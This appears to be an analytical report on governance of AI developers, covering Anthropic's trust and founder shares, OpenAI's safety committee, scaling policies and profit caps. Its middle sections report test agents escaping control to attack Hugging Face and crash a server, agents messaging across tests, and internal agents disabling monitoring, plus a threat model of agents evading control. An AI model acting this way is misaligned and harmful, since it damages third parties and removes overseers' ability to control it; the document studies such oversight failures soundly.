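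After Class F ends, the Class A shareholders decide general matters, but the board divides into three groups that face election in different years. KSL compares this with the US Senate. A hostile investor would need several years to replace the directors elected by ordinary stockholders, and would still face the trust's majority, which does not expire. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. More precisely, the trust would choose the people who run it, since Anthropic says in its prospectus that trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management.

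### Three disputes

#### The trust wants to replace the chief executive

The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit explains. They would have to persuade the directors they elected, or replace them. Dismissing him takes four votes on a full board of seven. If the other three directors support Amodei, all four of the trust's directors must vote against him.

An empty board seat could leave three directors on each side of a motion against Amodei. The motion would then fail, even though a conflict of interest would bar him from casting the deciding vote. The trustees would therefore need to fill every seat before they acted, and a sudden appointment might warn the company of their plans.

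The number of trustees who must agree depends on the trust agreement, which was not public on 7 October 2026, according to loops. A separate voting agreement, to which the trust appears to be a party, was not public either. In theory, the voting agreement could require the trustees to appoint particular people, which would make their power much weaker than it looks, though there is no evidence that it does.

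Amodei could also lose his job and keep his seat on the board. The Class F share carries the right to fill the seats that the trust does not control, so his fellow founders could re-elect him. He would keep his vote in the LLC as long as he counted as a continuing founder. His successor would then have to work with a predecessor who still helped decide every stockholder vote. OpenAI's directors in 2023 had to worry about employees and investors, but Altman had no such legal power to use against them.

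#### Stockholders want to abolish the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make any important change to the trust. The trustees and stockholders could agree on it. Until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, the trustees and directors could also agree on it. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could impose it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" and said the required majority would rise as the trust's power grew.

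Accounts of that majority differ. Longterm Wiki (2026), a website that uses an AI model to check claims against source documents, puts it at 85% of voting power from November 2025. It lists 75% for the earlier rule, which it says applied only under certain conditions. However, loops read the certificate that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 and found no way for other stockholders to override the trust. Under that certificate, the Class T share could become an ordinary share only if the trust and supermajorities of several share classes consented. In their post, loops assumed that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement.

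Both accounts may be right, if Anthropic changed the certificate or kept the failsafe in another document. But the flotation introduced Class E and Class F shares and new voting rules, so neither account establishes the majority that applies now. The 85% figure still helps show how much the founders' shares matter.

Public investors could not abolish the trust if the founders opposed them, whether or not the Class F share counts toward the required 85%. If the rule is 85% of general voting power and Class F counts, everyone apart from the founders has less than 39% of the vote. If only Class A shares vote, everyone else has about 78%, because the seven founders own about 22% of that class.

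#### Founders and employees want to overrule the trust

Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The Class F vote would require at least four founders to agree. The employees seem to take part through Class E, which votes only on limited matters. Class E did not exist before the flotation, so earlier figures do not show what majority of employees the current rules require.

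A high threshold for employees would be reassuring in normal times but might offer much less protection in a crisis. About 91% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter demanding Altman's return. If Anthropic's staff reacted the same way to Dario Amodei's dismissal, they would meet even a 90% threshold.

Employees could also save the trust by refusing to help the founders. Some people join Anthropic because they care about safety, and they might refuse if they believed that the trustees had dismissed Amodei for good reason. The outcome would depend on what the staff knew, and managers would have much better access to the staff than five part-time trustees would. The trustees would need to make their case faster than OpenAI's directors did.

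The founders and employees also have money at stake. Each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price, and many employees own stock or options. If these groups can overrule the trust, the people without a financial stake do not make the final decision on the most important question, and Anthropic falls short of mission accountability. The trustees can still make a dispute public and damaging, which may deter the founders from using their power, but this gives the trustees influence rather than control.

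### Guardians who can be removed

These problems have worried people outside the company for years. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, according to *TIME*, investors put frantic questions to Anthropic's lawyer Brian Israel, because Anthropic also had a structure designed to resist investors. They feared that the trust might be too strong. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online post, raised the opposite fear, that stockholders might be able to overrule or abolish it. A commenter on the post distinguished governance that is ineffective by design from governance that looks sound on paper but fails in practice. OpenAI's board in 2023 was a failure in practice, whereas a trust that interested parties can lawfully set aside would be closer to a failure by design.

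Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, has used the example of Ben & Jerry's to explain why a company might want such a weakness. An independent board protected the ice-cream maker's social mission after Unilever bought it. When Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, seven American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion. Fried told Fortune (2026) that the board's members could do whatever they liked, however much it hurt Unilever, and that nobody could easily remove them.

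Anthropic's failsafe is a reasonable answer to that risk. Trustees can be foolish or stubborn, and the public did not elect them. Anthropic admitted in 2023 that people rarely get such a structure right at the first attempt. But stockholders who can vote out bad trustees can also vote out good ones. A high threshold helps, because it is hard to get 85% of stockholders to agree unless something has gone badly wrong. It helps less if a few people control most of the votes.

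Class F has made it much harder for public investors to act against the trust on their own, so the danger described in Fortune's June 2026 headline, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, is no longer the main one. The trustees now have more to fear from the founders and their staff. Anthropic argued in 2023 that changing the trust should become harder as the stakes rose. If the founders and employees can now overrule the trust more easily than 85% of stockholders could before, the company has made it easier instead.

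#### The unpublished agreement

Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, but three years later outsiders still could not read the agreement that governed it. In their summary, Morley and colleagues mentioned a required supermajority and wrote that stockholders with a large enough stake could enforce the trust. They did not give either threshold, and whether the trust is a serious constraint depends on both.

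Companies often keep agreements with their investors private, and some terms may have been commercially sensitive, but neither is a good reason to hide the voting thresholds, which contain no information about customers or technology. In a post, loops called for immediate publication but was fairly relaxed about a delay of a month or two, since Anthropic might release the documents as part of the flotation. Publication would let outsiders test the company's claims about the trust, but it would not make up for the years in which employees and policymakers had to accept those claims without being able to check them.

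### What the trustees know about AI

The first trustees came from different fields. Jason Matheny ran RAND, a policy research organisation, and Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a charity working on global poverty. Neil "Buddy" Shah ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures, a group of charities. Paul Christiano, now a director of the OpenAI Foundation, was the only one whose job was technical AI safety research.

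Of these five, only Shah was still a trustee in October 2026. Lichtenberg lists the other three trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. One seat was empty. Anthropic (2026) had announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, in January, but he was not on Lichtenberg's October list.

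Mowshowitz says the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The evidence mostly supports him, although the change is smaller than this suggests, from one AI safety specialist among five trustees to none among four. Anthropic's prospectus still lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise.

There is a good case for appointing generalists, since the trustees choose directors and do not examine models. Bernanke has run an institution that had to resist political pressure, and Stubbs can follow a technical argument. AI researchers might also come from the same small circle as the founders and find it harder to oppose them.

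Even so, the trustees have to recognise when something is going wrong. Suppose Anthropic's staff report that a new model passed its safety tests, but the model probably realised it was being tested. A trustee who has worked on such evaluations would know to ask how far to trust the result, while one without that experience may need a company employee to explain why it matters. The directors thought to represent the trust in October also came from business and government, so the founders had most of the technical knowledge on the board. Adding one trustee with Christiano's background, or a small technical staff that answered only to the trust, would fix much of this problem at little cost.

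### Relying on seven founders

Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That description is reasonable, because they left OpenAI over safety and have stayed together since. If investors demanded that Anthropic release a dangerous model, the founders could ignore them.

But their votes protect the founders' view of the mission, even if that view changes. Founders may sincerely persuade themselves that the company has to race because its rivals are worse. The deadlock rule does little to protect against such a change, because it matters only when the founders disagree. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts their unity with Musk's personal control of SpaceX. That unity is also a reason to doubt that they would restrain one another, especially as the chief executive and president are siblings.

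Founder control also reduces the power of stockholders who care about the public. Investors in Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns on the subject, The Straits Times reports. An investor who asked Anthropic to test its models more carefully would likewise have no more power than one who asked for less testing.

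Investors may not mind founder control. Since 1980, technology companies that went public with more than one share class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, according to figures from Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Companies with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The difference may only reflect the ability of founders of promising companies to demand better terms. It also measures only returns to shareholders, not how founders treat everyone else.

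### A trust or a nonprofit parent

Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the company than the OpenAI Foundation's directors are. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board they supervise, while none of Anthropic's four trustees in October 2026 sat on the company's board. The trustees can therefore review a bad board decision without having voted for it. But the Foundation's position is more secure, because nobody can take away its Class N shares without its consent, whereas Anthropic's founders and employees can apparently overrule the trust.

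The OpenAI Foundation is also much richer than Anthropic's trust. Its stake in OpenAI could pay for as many investigators as it wanted, though it has shown little sign of hiring any. The trust has only one share, which pays nothing. Anthropic has set aside about 5% of its stock for charity, but that stock belongs to the company's Public Benefit Fund, not the trust. The trustees can ask Anthropic for help, but if it says the request is unreasonable, they have no obvious way to make it comply other than replacing directors. At OpenAI, the Foundation's board settles such disagreements itself.

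A well-chosen group of trustees could still do better than a rich foundation that rarely uses its powers, so it matters that legal enforcement of the trustees' duties is weak. State attorneys general can act if the OpenAI Foundation neglects its charitable mission. Anthropic's trust agreement instead gives enforcement rights to the company and to large, long-standing stockholders. They have an obvious reason to sue trustees who disregard investors' interests, but much less reason to sue trustees who become too friendly with management and neglect the public.

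## Who can stop a release or a training run

Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation can both replace directors, but that does not stop an imminent release. *Stopping authority* is the right to delay a release or a training run with an order that binds managers and needs nobody else's consent. Advisers lack it because managers can ignore their advice. The power to dismiss people usually takes effect too late. Anthropic's trust could punish a board for releasing a harmful model but could not recall the model. Directors who expect to lose their seats may be more careful beforehand, but only if they think the trustees will find out.

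Overseers may have a right to approve a release beforehand or only a power to halt it. The difference matters when they do nothing, because a release that needs their approval has to wait, while one they can only halt goes ahead. If managers send them a long test report on Thursday evening and nobody has time to read it, the company can still release the model unless it needs their approval.

Either form can fail in practice. Overseers need to hear about a problem in time to prevent harm, and they need technical staff who can judge whether managers' reassurances are sound. It helps to agree on what evidence would trigger a stop before anyone knows how much the delay will cost. People who stop a profitable model need protection, as do employees who report the problem.

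### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee began in May 2024 as an advisory body to the full board, with Altman in one of its four seats (OpenAI, 2024). He was therefore advising on decisions that he also carried out as chief executive. The other members were Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command, joined in June. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later. Altman left before the end of 2024.

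By autumn 2025 Kolter chaired a four-member committee, and the other three members also sat on the company's board, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. If nobody has left since and the committee decides by majority, the three members who also sit on the company's board can outvote the two who don't.

The agreement with the California Attorney General gives the committee both forms of stopping authority. OpenAI Group must sign a contract granting the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can also require safeguards, including a halt to a release, even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Members must base their decisions only on the mission, and OpenAI must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority.

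The attorney general receives a copy of the contract, but the public does not. In the agreement, the parties describe the approval right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, so its scope depends on a practice that outsiders have never seen. Not For Private Gain presumes that the right remains in place but could not confirm it.

As an observer on the company's board, Kolter also receives any extra safety information that managers send the board. This is more than most outside overseers get, but he may never learn of a problem that managers keep to themselves or fail to recognise.

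His position is not very secure either. The agreement made him chair when the restructuring closed and requires that the chair stay off the company's board, but it sets no minimum term. The Foundation's directors, most of whom sit on both boards, could replace him with someone else who is not on the company's board.

#### What Kolter told the court

Shortly after the restructuring, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether his committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He answered the question in May 2026, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Besides the two formal requests for delay, which met no resistance, he described many other cases in which the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review. According to Not For Private Gain, these requests had delayed those models too.

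The informal delays are perhaps the more encouraging part of his testimony. They suggest that the company does hold models for the committee's review, so a member who is unsure can gain time by asking a question, without first having to win an argument.

The formal requests are harder to interpret. The company agreed to them, so they do not show what would happen if it refused. Kolter also did not say in his testimony which models the committee delayed, for how long, over what danger, or whether anything changed as a result. His description would fit either a one-week delay to finish paperwork or a three-month delay to work on safeguards against biological weapons.

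OpenAI could publish the number and length of the delays without revealing anything dangerous. There are good reasons to keep some other details private, since a detailed account of a weakness could help somebody exploit it, and members may speak more frankly in private. The public knows about the delays because Musk, who owns a competitor, sued OpenAI. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, says in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that it is hard to know how well such companies are governed because they have to disclose so little.

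### Who knew about the Hugging Face attack

The committee faced its hardest known test in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of experimental models. OpenAI ran the models as agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. About 700 of these agents attacked Hugging Face. They copied private code and reached five customer datasets, though Hugging Face found no damage to other customers' models, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

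The table sets out what people at OpenAI knew at each stage and what they decided, mostly as Not For Private Gain reconstructs it.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| May | A team noticed agents from separate tests exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance | No known decision |
| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests | They advised that stopping the tests "was not required" |
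| 4–7 July | Agents had crashed an internal server | The company repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI did not know that the attack was under way | None |
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible | OpenAI made this public and said the committee would oversee its investigation |

Employees appear to have made these decisions, and no public account mentions a director at any point before the attack. The committee's members may have known of the earlier escapes and misjudged the danger when they let the tests go on. It seems more likely that they did not know, and so could not use their legal authority. That is no more reassuring, since it means that a committee with an approval right over safety missed two months of warnings.

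According to Xinhua's account of California's lawsuit, OpenAI has acknowledged to state investigators more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but has publicly disclosed only 27. The number of incidents matters as well as their seriousness, because an overseer may reasonably treat one escape as an oddity but would want to know why the tests are still running after hearing about 80. One OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", but it is unclear how many the committee had heard about.

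In OpenAI's defence, all of this is easier to see in hindsight. Engineers who test experimental software see strange behaviour constantly, and they would get little done if they stopped for all of it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company ignored or missed the signs for weeks. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The hindsight argument is fairly strong for May, when nobody understood the messages. It is weaker for 27 June, and weaker still for 7 July, when the company restarted the tests three days after its own agents had brought down a server.

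A simple rule could have helped most at that restart. OpenAI could have required someone outside the testing team to approve resuming the tests after any escape. The attack began four days after the tests resumed, so even a one-week review would have delayed the restart past that weekend and given someone a chance to ask how the agents had reached the server. A short stop to one set of tests would also have been far less disruptive than the pauses OpenAI later imposed on itself.

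OpenAI's decision to have the committee oversee the investigation was sensible, unless the committee's own conduct also needs investigating. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by 11 September, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's reporting. OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety.

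#### Employees who raise concerns

A part-time committee learns about most problems from employees, directly or through their managers. Three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the committee in October 2026, the week after OpenAI dismissed them. They argued in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that examined the incident independently.

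They deny leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Balesni writes that he discussed his work on industry-wide safety commitments with board members and senior executives, and believed they supported it. Wang says she opened a sensitive email by accident because the IT department had not removed her access to an executive's inbox. She says she reported it within minutes.

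This is the three researchers' account, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals. Even so, colleagues who cannot tell what the three did wrong may decide it is safer to say nothing. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A right to report directly to the committee would also help, especially if managers had to wait for the committee to hear the case before dismissing anyone who had used it.

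### Danger before a release

Control over releases makes most sense if a model becomes dangerous when customers get it. No customers were involved in the Hugging Face attack or in an episode that OpenAI reported in October 2026. OpenAI found that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

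Christiano expects the worst danger to arise inside the companies too. Once AI systems can do all AI research, he argues, each improvement gives a developer more and better automated researchers, who can produce the next improvement faster. Within six months this could bring more algorithmic progress than the past decade did. Developers also train agents to maximize reward, which may teach the agents to evade human control. He puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stresses that these are subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

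If the dangerous step is a company using its own model to build the next one, a committee that can only block sales cannot prevent it. One can accept this conclusion while doubting his numbers.

Whether OpenAI's committee can also stop a training run depends on how one reads the company's agreement with California. The committee's remit covers "model development and deployment", and development includes training. Within that remit, it has the right to approve the company's safety and security actions, which might include starting a risky training run. But the only drastic measure named in the agreement is halting a release, and OpenAI could argue that the words "up to and including" make this the most the committee can demand. The better reading is probably that a committee able to hold back a finished product can also impose a lesser measure, such as a week's pause in training. However,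 a pause in the company's largest training run could cost more than a delayed release, so it might not count as a lesser measure.

An approval right works better for releases than for training. A release happens on a particular day, so people can prepare for a review. Training goes on for months, with thousands of small decisions and no natural moment to ask permission, so the committee would have to approve either almost everything or only the initial plan. For training and internal use, it would be better to combine a power to halt with fixed points at which work stops automatically until someone approves it.

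OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. Nine days earlier, the company had announced Control Room, which it calls "a new way to track and stop AI workloads" on its *Safety* page. Such tools are necessary because nobody can stop a run they cannot find, but they don't settle who may use them against the researchers' wishes.

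### Promises written in advance

Both companies have published rules about when they will stop. The table compares the main ones.

| Document | What triggers it | What the company promises | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A model reaches "critical" capability in biology or chemistry, hacking, or AI research | To stop further development | The chief executive or a delegate, on advice from staff; the committee can intervene |
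| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Mostly risks from models it releases | Safeguards, with no equivalent promise to stop development | OpenAI's managers |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy before version 3.0 | Safeguards fall behind capability | To pause | Anthropic |
| The same policy from version 3.0, February 2026 | The same, but only with a significant lead over competitors | To pause | Anthropic's executives |
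| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A careful rival comes close to AGI first | To stop competing and assist | Not specified |

#### OpenAI's two frameworks

Stokel-Walker explains that, under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision. This power is missing from the framework because OpenAI has not updated it since before the restructuring, although it promised to review it at least once a year.

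OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with laws in California and Europe. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of OpenAI's older framework. The newer framework leaves out the promise to stop development at critical capability and the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging when a model has crossed a threshold. The older framework provides for outside evaluations, while under the newer one OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The older framework also covers models that OpenAI uses only internally.

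California can fine OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, which makes narrower promises than the older one. No specific penalty backs the older framework's broader promises. This gives a company an understandable reason to promise less, since broader promises would expose it to more fines. The older framework also remains in effect, and OpenAI acted on it in August 2026, when it paused some work as its Astra model approached critical hacking capability. But the promise to stop development appears only in the older framework, so it would end if OpenAI dropped that framework.

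Astra exposed another weakness. OpenAI had put off deciding what safeguards a critical model would need, and planned to add them to its framework before any model reached that level. When it announced on 1 September that Astra had reached it, the framework still had none. By then OpenAI had introduced isolated testing, tighter network access, stronger protection against theft and more monitoring. These measures may well be adequate, but the company chose them when it already had a valuable model waiting, a situation that a trigger agreed in advance is supposed to avoid.

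#### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Under Anthropic's policy, the safeguards a model needs depend on what the model can do. In earlier versions, the company promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that version 3.0 had dropped that pledge and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

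The change has some logic, because a pause prevents more harm when no rival is close behind. In the earlier example, a rival had an 80% chance of releasing an equally dangerous model anyway, so waiting prevented $2 billion of expected harm and cost $3 billion. If the company had a real lead and that chance fell to 20%, waiting would prevent $8 billion of expected harm for the same cost.

If several developers are within a few months of each other, a rule like Anthropic's would not require any of them to pause, because none would have a significant lead. This is true even if they would all prefer that everyone paused. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead, and it is much harder for outsiders to check a company's view of its rivals than to check its safeguards.

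Nathan Calvin, who co-wrote Not For Private Gain's report, includes the change in a list of complaints about Anthropic, which Mowshowitz's newsletter reproduces in the post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He adds that Anthropic was the first company to supplement its main policy with a weaker compliance framework, and that this framework places no binding requirements on internal use. If he is right, neither company's legally required promises cover the stage at which the Hugging Face incident arose. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model.

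Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom* reports that under version 3.0 the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" give final approval to risk reports, and the company then shares them with its board and the trust. By that account, the people independent of management are told of the judgement but do not make it.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL. Narasimhan's background is relevant because drug companies have to stop trials when patients come to harm. But Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus for managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. If the whole board has no clear right to decide, a committee of two of its members probably has none either. The directors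 could still order Amodei to hold a model back, as any board can instruct its chief executive, if they heard about it in time and a majority agreed.

#### Stopping for a rival

OpenAI's Charter contains the most unusual of these triggers. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and help it instead. OpenAI leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

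Under its new policy, Anthropic treats a close competitor as a reason to continue, while OpenAI promised in its Charter that a close and careful competitor would be a reason to stop. In his list, Calvin attributes to Anthropic the comment that "you can't do safety from second place". The Charter is based on the opposite assumption, that a company in second place can do safety by helping whoever is in first.

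The promise seems very unlikely to take effect. OpenAI's leaders would have to concede that a rival was ahead, that it was careful, and that it was close to a threshold nobody has defined precisely. Each of these is a matter of opinion, and they would have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to disagree. Altman has said that he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he believes that, he probably doesn't think anyone else will get there first.

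Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the promise and to describe what it has done to prepare. Modest preparation could include naming the people who would judge whether a rival qualified and having the Safety and Security Committee review the question once a year. No published rule currently lets the committee start the process.

### Who ordered the pauses of 2026

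OpenAI and Anthropic both paused or delayed work in 2026. In August OpenAI announced that "a significant number of workloads" involving Astra would remain paused until they met stricter security standards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI had also paused some of its training for two weeks. Later, OpenAI paused work again in September, when it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed its next training run.

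These pauses are weak evidence that independent overseers can make a developer slow down. OpenAI announced its pauses in the company's name and has not said who ordered them. They cannot be the two delays that Kolter described, because he testified in May. In its November account, OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and that the committee oversees the process. That would be true whether the committee demanded a pause or was only told about it. At Anthropic, too, the public evidence suggests that executives made the decision.

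Executives had their own reasons to stop. By August OpenAI had suffered a public failure, and another could have brought regulation or frightened customers. Many of its staff also wanted a slower pace. Korbak and colleagues write that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. In 2023 the employees' threat to leave had defeated the directors who dismissed Altman, but in 2026 some of the pressure from employees favored caution.

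This does not make the pauses insincere, but a chief executive who orders a pause can also end it. The authority to stop a release or a training run exists for cases in which he does not want to stop. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, less than seven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. If the committee had to approve that restart, its authority already covers training, and OpenAI could show this by publishing the date of the approval.

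## Limits on profit, and who owns the gains

Directors who delay a model face pressure from investors whose shares lose value during the delay. A limit on profit can ease that pressure, because investors who can't earn more than a fixed sum have less reason to gamble on a huge success. It can also spread the gains beyond a developer's owners if AI proves extraordinarily profitable. A rule that serves one of these aims may do little for the other.

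### How a limit affects risk-taking

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion. Its managers can proceed carefully, which keeps it at that value, or rush, which gives an even chance of $10 trillion or nothing. Rushing is worth $5 trillion on average, so ordinary stockholders prefer it. If investors' total returns are capped at $1 trillion, rushing is worth only $500 billion to them on average, so they prefer caution.

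The same limit has no effect on a younger company. If the company is worth $100 billion and rushing offers an even chance of $1 trillion or nothing, investors would keep the whole gain, so they would still want to rush. A limit makes investors cautious only when the company's value is close to it.

Under OpenAI's original design, the nonprofit would receive any money above the limit. In the first example, it would get nothing if the company were careful and have a 50% chance of $9 trillion if the company rushed. That would give the nonprofit a stronger financial reason to rush than anyone else. The limit therefore reduces risk only if the nonprofit's directors care more about the mission than about the nonprofit's wealth. Sharing the gains depends less on motives, since a legal claim to the excess is enough.

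### The cap of 2019

OpenAI called its first for-profit arm a "capped-profit" company. Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times what they put in, so an investment of $10 million could return at most $1 billion, as TechCrunch explained at the time. If that stake would otherwise have been worth $5 billion, the other $4 billion would go to the nonprofit.

The first round included Khosla Ventures and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, according to Fortune (2019). Microsoft invested later, and OpenAI declined to disclose the details of Microsoft's terms. OpenAI justified the first investors' cap by the risks they faced, and it expected later caps to be lower. It negotiated those with each investor individually, and Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", according to an online post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. But The Economist reported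 in 2023 that a rule change would let the hundredfold cap rise over time. If it rose by 20% a year, it would exceed 600 times the investment within ten years.

Even a hundredfold cap on returns can limit what investors earn. In March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI shifts value to US$1.25 trillion as funding talks finalise*. Ignoring dilution from later share issues, a hundredfold cap would by then have limited the returns of anyone who invested when the company was worth less than about $8.5 billion.

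### The cap and the stake compared

The October 2025 restructuring replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares and gave the OpenAI Foundation 26% of them, then worth about $130 billion. Before that, according to Not for Private Gain, the nonprofit had the right to all profits above the caps and held about 2% of the equity, a figure based on 2023 reporting.

Suppose that investors' capped claims totaled $1 trillion and the company eventually paid out its whole value, *V*. If we ignore the 2%, the nonprofit would get nothing until *V* reached $1 trillion, and *V* − $1 trillion after that. A 26% stake would pay 0.26 × *V* at every value. The two payouts are equal when 0.74 × *V* is $1 trillion, or when *V* is about $1.35 trillion.

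| Company's value | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The break-even point is proportional to the total of the caps. If the caps actually totaled $500 billion, the break-even point is about $676 billion, which OpenAI's valuation had passed by March 2026.

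The 26% stake is better for the nonprofit whenever OpenAI is merely one of the world's most valuable companies, but the cap is much better if OpenAI succeeds on the scale its founders described. If the company could only end up worth $1 trillion or $10 trillion, the cap would be worth more to the nonprofit on average as long as the chance of $10 trillion was above about 4%. In 2019 OpenAI expected that success would bring "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and employees. Anyone who believed that should have been very reluctant to trade the excess for a 26% stake.

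Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, objected that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. Transformer reported that he thought a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. OpenAI replies that the nonprofit's board approved the terms unanimously, with help from independent financial advisers. All but one of the board's members were also about to become directors of the new company, so their unanimity is weak evidence that the price was fair.

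A better defence of the change is that the nonprofit could get money sooner. Taylor wrote that it now has a path to major resources "before AGI arrives". Money for protection against engineered diseases is worth more before an attack than after it, and the old arrangement might have paid the nonprofit almost nothing for decades. Not for Private Gain also counts earlier spending as a benefit of the change. This is a good reason for the nonprofit to hold some ordinary shares, but it doesn't explain why it had to give up the whole excess. For instance, it could have taken a smaller stake and kept half of everything above $5 trillion.

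#### The warrant

To make up for the loss of the excess, OpenAI gave the Foundation a warrant, a contractual right to receive more shares later. If OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the Foundation gets additional shares, and the higher the price, the more it gets. OpenAI says the Foundation's stake and warrant together position it to be the largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success. That claim depends on the warrant, because Microsoft began with slightly more shares than the Foundation.

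OpenAI has not published how many shares the warrant could bring. In the example above, the warrant would have to raise the Foundation's holding from 26% of the company to 90% to match the cap at $10 trillion, which seems very unlikely. According to the Foundation's tax filing, as reported by The New York Times and relayed by Slashdot, the Foundation had $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares at the end of 2025. Those rights are probably the warrant, which would mean it was worth less than a fifth as much as the Foundation's stake.

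The Foundation's percentage has probably fallen since. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money. If the Foundation bought none of the new shares, its stake would have fallen from 26% to about 22%, worth roughly $190 billion. That is consistent with what Not for Private Gain reported in September, which was close to $200 billion.

### Windfall clauses and a stake for the government

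A windfall clause is a promise to give away a rising share of any extreme future profits. A company might promise nothing from its first $100 billion of yearly profit, 10% of the next $900 billion and half of everything above $1 trillion. It would then owe nothing in a year when it earned $50 billion, and $590 billion in a year when it earned $2 trillion.

Investors should find a windfall clause easier to accept than a cap, since they keep part of every extra dollar. For the same reason, it does less to discourage risk. If a clause took half of everything above $1 trillion in the gamble described earlier, rushing would still be worth $2.75 trillion to investors on average, compared with $1 trillion for being careful. A windfall clause is mainly a way to share gains, and it needs somebody who can enforce it against a company that has become extremely powerful.

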